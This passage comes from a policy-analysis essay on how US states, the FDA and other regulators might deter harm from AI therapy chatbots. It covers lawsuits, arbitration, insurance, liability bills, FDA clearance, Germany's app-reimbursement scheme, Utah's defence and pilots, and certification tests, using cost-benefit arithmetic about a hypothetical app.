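| Maine, AI therapy | Yes, if they paid for the service and lost money or property | Actual damages or restitution, plus legal fees |
| Illinois and Nevada, AI therapy | Acts give no such right | Ordinary injury claims only |
| New York, companion chatbots | No | Ordinary injury claims only |

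A subscriber to the example app, who pays $120 a year, might recover that sum and up to $360 more in Vermont. Both amounts are based on the price paid, so a user of a free app could claim neither. California's $1,000 does not depend on the price, so it suits free chatbots better.

If all 5,000 users could each claim $1,000, the company would owe $5 million. An 8.4% chance of paying that would cancel its $420,000 gain, provided it had the money. Like the wiretap claims against hospitals, these claims work as a flat fine per person and have similar faults. The parties could dispute what counts as one violation under SB 243, and a company could owe a huge total for a technical breach, although each user must at least show some injury.

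Many companies' terms include an arbitration clause that requires customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator one at a time, so they can't combine their claims. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court held that federal law protects such clauses even where a state wants to allow group claims. A state legislature therefore can't solve the problem just by giving people a right to sue. Few users would go through arbitration alone for $1,000, though the right to legal fees may interest some lawyers.

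These clauses matter less after a death, because the parents may never have accepted the terms and a child can often cancel a contract. They also do not protect every defendant. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that a federal judge refused to let Microsoft force ChatGPT users' claims into arbitration. That case did not involve injuries, so it is a weak guide to how courts would treat injury claims.

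### Clinicians who use AI

A patient who sues a therapist or doctor for malpractice must show that the clinician failed to meet the standard of a reasonable professional and that this caused the injury. Using AI does not change that test. A therapist who signs a treatment plan without reading it is careless whether a student or a chatbot wrote it. The Illinois act strengthens the patient's case by making the professional responsible for the system's output, while Colorado and Rhode Island limit clinicians' responsibility for a vendor's faults.

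In such a case, the vendor will say that the clinician should have noticed the error, and the clinician will say that the tool was defective. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) describes proposed bills on both points. One would extend malpractice to negligent or excessive reliance on AI. Another would stop AI companies from avoiding liability by arguing that a clinician's failure to override the system broke the chain of causation.

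The second bill would matter for deterrence because the vendor can fix a fault for every clinic at once. If the clinician always takes the blame, the vendor has little reason to fix it unless clinicians stop buying. But if the vendor always took the blame, clinicians would have less reason to check.

Malpractice liability probably adds little to the fear of losing a licence. The solo therapist could save $3,000 a year by letting a chatbot talk to her clients. If this created a one in 1,000 chance each year of a $500,000 claim, the expected damages would be $500 a year, the same as a 5% chance of a $10,000 fine. Her insurer would probably pay the damages, whereas she would usually have to pay a fine herself. A claim could still raise her premium and take up years of her time.

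### Insurance

Insurance weakens deterrence if the premium is the same however the company behaves, but it can strengthen deterrence if the premium reflects the risk. In the example, an insurer that covered the start-up for the full $2 million per injury would expect to pay $200,000 a year, or $40 per user. It could offer a $100,000 discount for the safeguard, giving the start-up good reason to spend $60,000 on it. This incentive is the main argument for compulsory insurance, which would also give injured users someone able to compensate them.

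The premium would take almost half of the app's annual profit of $84 per user, before the insurer added its own costs. Some companies would leave, including any whose apps help more people than they hurt. Compulsory insurance makes little sense in Illinois while the product is illegal, but a state like Utah could require it as a condition of operating.

Insurers may not want to cover AI providers, because they have little data on how often chatbots injure people and one faulty update could injure many customers at once. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. An AI provider whose insurer adopts them may need a separate policy.

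Clinicians are in a better position, because malpractice policies cover professional negligence, and failing to check an AI note properly probably counts. Coverage is less certain if a chatbot treated the patient on its own, or if the state had banned that use, since policies often exclude unlawful acts. An insurer that asked about AI before renewing a policy could therefore deter forbidden use more cheaply than a licensing board can. It is unclear how many insurers ask.

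### The liability bills of 2026

States introduced about 20 bills on AI liability in the first half of 2026 and had passed none by the summer, according to Manatt Health. Most legislatures had finished for the year by then. Vermont and Tennessee did let individuals sue under their new therapy laws, but those rights cover specific conduct and do not settle who is liable when AI causes harm.

One bill that died would have treated chatbots as products and made their providers strictly liable for injuries. Another would limit a company's ability to disclaim liability for harmful or misleading answers, and would make it strictly liable in certain cases where minors harm themselves. Senator Marsha Blackburn's federal draft would impose a duty of care on developers and let injured people sue.

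Under strict liability, plaintiffs would not have to prove what precautions OpenAI should have taken, which perhaps only OpenAI knows. They would still have to prove what caused the harm, and a start-up could still be unable to pay damages.

The case against extending product liability at all is also serious. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) concludes that the benefits of product liability are often too small to justify its costs. Companies already lose sales when their products hurt people, and regulators already impose safety rules, so lawsuits may add little safety. Both points are weaker for AI therapy because users in distress are poorly placed to judge whether a chatbot is safe, and many new state laws regulate what a company may claim or offer but set no standard for how well the product must work.

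Lawsuits, like wrongful fines, can drive out useful products, because a jury that feels sorry for a family may find against a careful company. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) argue in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* that safety standards set in advance can reduce this problem. A company that met the standard would face lower damages, or in some cases none, so it could offer a useful product without risking its survival on a jury's verdict.

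## Certification and approval before use

A company can cite a safety standard in court only if one exists and someone can tell whether the product meets it. A regulator or an independent body could check this before anyone uses the product. The law can make the check compulsory, as it does for new medicines, or leave it voluntary but reward certification, for example by having insurers pay for certified apps. Or it can give companies that meet a standard a defence if the state later accuses them of a violation.

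### What a certificate changes

The company behind the example app gains $420,000 a year by breaking the Illinois ban, partly because it has no lawful way to offer the same service there. Suppose the state allowed approved apps instead, and approval cost the company $150,000 a year in trials, paperwork and audits. The company would then gain only $150,000 a year by skipping approval. If approval also brought in $60,000 a year from clinics that won't buy an unapproved app, the gain from breaking the law would fall to $90,000.

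A missing certificate is also easier to spot than a harmful conversation. An investigator could compare app store listings with a public register, without having to argue about whether a chat amounted to therapy. Suppose the register raises the share of violations the state notices from 50% to 90%, and the share of its cases that it proves from 60% to 95%. The probability of a sanction would then rise from 12% to about 34%.

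| Rule | Yearly gain from breaking it | Sanction probability | Violations to count at $10,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban with no way to win approval | $420,000 | 12% | 350 |
| Approval, no public register | $150,000 | 12% | 125 |
| Approval with a register | $150,000 | 34% | 44 |
| Approval with a register and $60,000 of new business | $90,000 | 34% | 27 |

If approval brought in more than $150,000 of new business, the company would apply even without a fine.

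The register helps much less if companies can relabel their apps. The maker of a "self-care coach" will say the app needs no certificate, and the investigator will again have to read conversations.

Certification also gives an AI provider something to lose, as a licence does for a therapist. If a certificate is worth $1 million in future profit, losing it costs the company as much as paying 100 maximum fines in Illinois. The regulator can withdraw a certificate without having to collect any money, so the threat also works against a foreign company.

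### The FDA and the wellness exemption

Federal law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) applies the same test to psychiatric conditions. New devices like these generally need FDA authorisation before sale. Software makers mostly use 510(k) clearance, for a device substantially equivalent to one already on the market, or the De Novo route, for a new type of device with low or moderate risk.

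Congress exempted software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. Under the FDA's January 2026 guidance on wellness products, an app may claim to help with stress but not to treat an anxiety disorder, according to *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), a tracker published by an app maker. The same chatbot could therefore be a wellness product or an unauthorised device, depending on what its maker claims. States use different criteria, so a stress app that needs no federal approval may still be illegal in Illinois.

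The FDA has also chosen not to enforce some of its existing rules. In 2022 it announced this approach, known as enforcement discretion, for psychiatric software it considered lower-risk. By August 2025 it had not acted against any mental health chatbot, according to DLA Piper's *A legislative and enforcement outlook for mental health chatbots* (2025).

The FDA's list of AI devices held 1,614 authorisations in September 2026, and Moen found no generative AI product for a mental health condition among them. In November, GAO, Congress's audit office, also reported in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* that the FDA had not authorised any chatbot for mental health care.

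The FDA does clear other psychiatric apps. In 2026 it cleared Motivista, a prescription app for the negative symptoms of schizophrenia, such as loss of motivation, though the app is not a conversational AI. Kuntz (2026), in *FDA Grants Clearance to Motivista*, reports that a phase 3 trial supported the application for clearance and that patients use the app alongside ordinary care.

The FDA has cleared at least one product in which patients talk to a language model, UpDoc's diabetes app. It guides patients through changes to their insulin doses under a plan set by their doctor. Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* explains that the model only handles the conversation, while a locked algorithm works out the dose. Reviewers can check such an algorithm thoroughly before sale. An AI therapist is harder to divide this way because it delivers the treatment through the conversation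 itself.

### What the FDA's advisers asked for

In November 2025 the FDA asked a panel of outside advisers to consider a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression who were not in therapy. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records that the panel thought the chatbot could shorten waits and widen access. The panel wanted figures on how often it missed signs of danger, and trials that compared it with something better than a waiting list, which was the only comparison used in the Therabot trial.

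The advisers were much more worried about a chatbot available without a prescription that would diagnose depression by itself. They did not think current AI could reliably rule out other illnesses or detect suicidal thoughts. For children, they wanted large paediatric trials and continuous oversight by a clinician.

The agency has not set a standard since then, but in August 2026 it published a discussion paper on how to assess generative AI devices before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). The paper sorts devices by how independently they act and how serious an error would be, according to *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), a response from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that broadly supports the idea. An unsupervised therapy chatbot would presumably score high on both.

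### Woebot

Woebot is the best-known case of a therapy chatbot that sought approval. It launched on Facebook Messenger in 2017 and taught techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy. It interpreted what people wrote but chose its replies by fixed rules, so it could not generate new ones as ChatGPT does. In 2021 the FDA gave the company's product for postpartum depression a "breakthrough" designation, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). The designation speeds up review but does not guarantee approval.

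The company shut down its main app on June 30, 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, told the health news site STAT that the app closed because of the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. Aguilar (2025), who interviewed her, added that this had been a problem even before the company tried to add generative AI to the product.

A founder has some reason to blame a regulator when a product fails, and Woebot has not published what it spent on approval. *Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being* (Cooper, Guridi et al., 2026) gives competition from newer chatbots whose makers did not seek approval as a second cause. The two explanations fit together, because a company can recover the cost of approval through its prices if all its rivals have to pay it too, but Woebot's rivals did not. Slingshot AI, for example, launched Ash without approval the month after Woebot closed.

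Cooper and colleagues also report that most earlier companies that sought approval for non-AI mental health tools went bankrupt during the process or soon after it. Some of these products may have had too few customers. Pear Therapeutics won authorisation to sell apps that treat addiction and insomnia but filed for bankruptcy in 2023, largely because insurers would not pay for them.

### Making approval worth having

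Germany addressed this problem by tying approval to payment. Since 2020, its public health insurers, which cover almost nine in ten residents, have had to pay for prescribed apps on an official list of "digital health applications" (DiGA, in the German abbreviation). A company applies to BfArM, the federal regulator of medicines and devices, which has three months to decide. The app must already qualify as a medical device under European law and meet rules on security and privacy. If the company can't yet prove that the app helps patients, BfArM can list it provisionally for a year, sometimes two, while the company runs a trial and the insurers pay.

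BfArM received roughly 200 applications in about the first four years, and companies withdrew around half of them, some probably to avoid a formal refusal. By the end of 2024 the agency had listed nearly 70 apps, about four in five of them provisionally at first, and had removed around ten. Mental health was the largest category. Insurers had spent more than €200 million.

In the first year, companies set their own price, which averaged a little over €500, usually for three months' use. After negotiation, the average fell to a little over €200. The maker of Zanadio, a weight-loss app, filed for insolvency in 2023 after arbitrators cut its price by more than half.

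The German figures show that companies will submit to a check if they expect to be paid for passing it, but not that patients stopped using unlisted apps, which companies can still sell as wellness products. The insurers also paid for many apps before anyone knew whether they worked.

The United States is trying something similar through Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people. In a pilot called TEMPO, the FDA lets selected companies offer unauthorised devices to patients in a new Medicare payment scheme. TEMPO is closer to a supervised trial than to certification, because the companies must report what happens to the patients and the FDA has not evaluated whether the devices work (*Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, FDA, 2026). Patients must also give enhanced consent, according to Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2*.

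Two mental health companies, SonderMind and Limbic, joined an FDA pilot in August 2026. SonderMind plans an app for people already receiving therapy or medication, and excludes people who are suicidal, the trade site MedTech Dive reported. Limbic's AI voice agent will conduct 20-minute therapy sessions by telephone. Clinicians review the sessions, receive safety alerts and can take over. Limbic submitted more than 100 pages of documents and nine peer-reviewed studies to join the pilot, and hopes to reach some of Medicare's 34 million beneficiaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot*.

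Medicare's scheme pays at most $180 to $360 per patient per year, according to Manatt Health. If Limbic treated one in 1,000 of the beneficiaries the scheme covers at the lower rate, it would take in about $6 million a year, equal to 600 maximum fines in Illinois. Few companies would risk that income to save the cost of a clinician.

Limbic may still conflict with Illinois law, which bars licensed professionals from letting AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients. Rhode Island's exemption for tools the FDA has reviewed and cleared would not obviously help either, because the FDA has not cleared Limbic.

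### Utah's legal defence

Utah offers companies protection from liability in place of money. A company that supplies a mental health chatbot can defend itself against an alleged violation if it has taken these steps:

1. It writes a policy for the chatbot. The policy must describe how licensed professionals took part in development, how the company regularly tests the chatbot and how it prevents discrimination against users, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check*.
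2. It files the policy with the state's Division of Consumer Protection, along with its name and address, the chatbot's name and a fee. The division may also charge a fee every year, as the text of the law on Counsel Stack shows.
3. It follows the policy and keeps records of how it developed and introduced the chatbot.
4. If someone brings a case, it proves that it did all this and was complying with the policy at the time of the violation, as Epstein Becker Green's *Utah Law Aims to Regulate AI Mental Health Chatbots* explains.

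The defence in Utah Legislature's *H.B. 452* (2025) would help a careful company whose chatbot makes a mistake that its tests missed, but not one that files an impressive policy and ignores it. However, the division only has to receive the policy, so nobody checks the chatbot until something goes wrong. The bill also included no extra money for the state to do this work.

The defence is worth only as much as the penalty it avoids. Utah's maximum fine is $2,500, so with a 12% chance of being sanctioned, a company would pay an average of $300 for each violation counted. If writing and following the policy cost $20,000 a year, a company concerned only with fines would adopt the policy if it expected the state to count at least 67 violations. A foreign company with a 1.5% chance of paying would need to expect at least 534. The risk of having to give up revenue would lower both numbers.

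Utah does not appear to have published how many companies have filed a policy, or which ones. A public list would cost the state almost nothing. Clinics and parents could use it to choose an app, which would give companies a reason to file even if they never expected a fine.

### Supervised trials

Utah also lets some companies test AI in care under agreements that relax particular rules. It signed one in January 2026 with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions, and another in March with an AI psychiatry company. In April, the state's medical licensing board demanded that the state suspend the Doctronic trial immediately. The board complained that nobody had consulted it, and argued that licensed practitioners should handle renewals. The state refused the next day, Manatt Health reports. It pointed out that a doctor still reviewed every renewal before it went to a pharmacy, but promised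 to consult the board about future health care agreements.

Doctors earn fees from this work, so the board's objection was not impartial. Its safety concern was still reasonable, because a trial in which doctors review every renewal shows little about what will happen when the review stops. If doctors checked 250 renewals and found no serious errors, they could be 95% confident only that the serious error rate was below 1.2%. At that rate, 100,000 unsupervised renewals could include 1,200 serious errors.

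These trials start slowly. Legion Health, which appears to be the psychiatry company from March, was still planning its pilot in early December (Constantin, 2026, *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah*). Its AI will renew some psychiatric prescriptions for stable patients. The $17 million Legion raised suggests that investors value a state's permission, whereas the Illinois ban made it harder for Yara to raise money.

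Other states have done less. Texas has a similar programme that no company has publicly used, and Connecticut will test up to five independent organisations that assess AI models. The Idaho and Iowa legislatures adjourned without passing bills that would have created a licence for AI that treats patients, with a two-year provisional stage and a new board to oversee it.

### Accreditation of hospitals

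The Joint Commission, a non-profit, already accredits most American hospitals and usually inspects them at least every three years. Medicare accepts its accreditation as evidence that a hospital meets federal safety conditions, so losing it can threaten much of a hospital's income. In September 2025 the commission and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published guidance on using AI responsibly. They asked hospitals to oversee their AI tools, test them locally, monitor them and report safety problems, and planned to follow the guidance with a voluntary certification.

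Inspectors can interview staff and read records, so they could find a chatbot that management has allowed to counsel patients, a kind of violation that complaints rarely expose. But inspectors cannot see what patients do on their own phones, and an AI provider that sells directly to the public has no accreditation to lose.

In a 2018 study in the *BMJ*, Lam and colleagues compared about 4,400 US hospitals, some accredited by private organizations and others inspected by state agencies. Patients of accredited hospitals were no less likely to die within 30 days, though they were slightly less likely to be readmitted. Both groups of hospitals were inspected, so the study can't show what would happen without inspections, but it gives little reason to expect a private accreditor to do better than the state.

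### What a certificate would have to test

A certifier needs a test that separates safe chatbots from dangerous ones, and researchers do not yet agree on one. In *InvisibleBench*, Madad (2025) proposed a pass-or-fail test for chatbots that support family carers, based partly on the Illinois act. Madad tested four models on 17 scripted scenarios, some of which lasted 20 or more exchanges and included hints of despair. The models caught 11.8% to 44.8% of the crises. Yet Nepal and colleagues found that chatbots recommended outside help in 99.7% of first replies to a suicidal user.

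The newer models in the second study may be better, but the tests also measured different things. Nepal's simulated users said openly that they were suicidal, while some of Madad's only hinted at it, so a company could pass one test and fail the other. Rankings also depend on which measure is used. DeepSeek Chat v3 had the best overall score in Madad's test, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught the most crises. Madad also fails a chatbot for suggesting that someone try therapy, which seems a harsh reading of the Illinois act. Madad's company makes a product for carers, so others should repeat the test before a regulator relies on it.

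Chatbots also change after approval. The FDA lets a company describe planned updates and how it will test them, then make those updates without a new application. This is harder for a company whose app runs on a model from OpenAI or Google, because the supplier decides when to replace the model. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research non-profit, told the FDA's advisers that evaluating constantly changing systems was nearly impossible, especially for an understaffed agency. Nicholas Jacobson, whose laboratory built Therabot, thought developers should test continuously and the FDA should audit how they do it. Two speakers from MIT wanted companies to give outside researchers a way to run their own tests.

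A certifier could afford to repeat a test after every update. Madad puts the cost at 3 to 10 cents per evaluation, so 3,000 simulated crises would cost between $90 and $300. If a chatbot handled all of them well, the certifier could be 95% confident that it would fail in fewer than one in 1,000 similar conversations. It is more expensive to find out whether simulated users behave like real ones, and whether passing the test means that fewer people come to harm.

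### Companies without a certificate

Certification favours large companies because much of its cost doesn't depend on how many people use the product. A $1 million trial costs $1 per user for an app with a million users and $200 per user for the example app. Paying for it would take more than two years of the example app's profit. Lower fees for small companies would help a little, but provisional approval, as in Germany, would help more because the company could earn money during the trial.

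A voluntary certificate can also attract untrustworthy companies. The economist Benjamin Edelman found that websites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Sites that users already trusted had less need for a seal, and TRUSTe had little reason to turn away paying customers. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission accused TRUSTe of skipping more than 1,000 of the annual checks it had promised. A certifier of therapy apps would have the same incentive to be lenient if the app companies chose and paid it.

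Approval may also weaken lawsuits. Michael Abrams of the advocacy group Public Citizen warned the FDA's advisers that companies might use authorisation as a defence against claims by people they had harmed. The Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that the strictest kind of approval blocks most injury claims under state law. 510(k) clearance, which recent psychiatric apps have used, gives companies much less protection.

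The FDA's process also mostly leaves out general-purpose chatbots. The chair of its advisory committee said at the start of the 2025 meeting that the discussion would not focus on them. OpenAI can say that it doesn't intend ChatGPT to treat depression, and certifying products that are intended to treat it would not change how ChatGPT answers a depressed user.

Even for therapy apps, the state would have to keep looking for companies that never apply for approval. App stores could help by checking the register before they list an app, which would reach foreign developers who ignore fines. The state would still need to investigate companies that sell through their own websites or claim to offer only wellness. If it doesn't, a company that obtains approval pays $150,000 a year that its unapproved rivals save, and it may close, as Woebot did. The fine for operating without a certificate can be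 smaller than the fine for breaking a ban, since it has to outweigh only the cost of approval, but the state still has to collect it often enough for companies to expect it.
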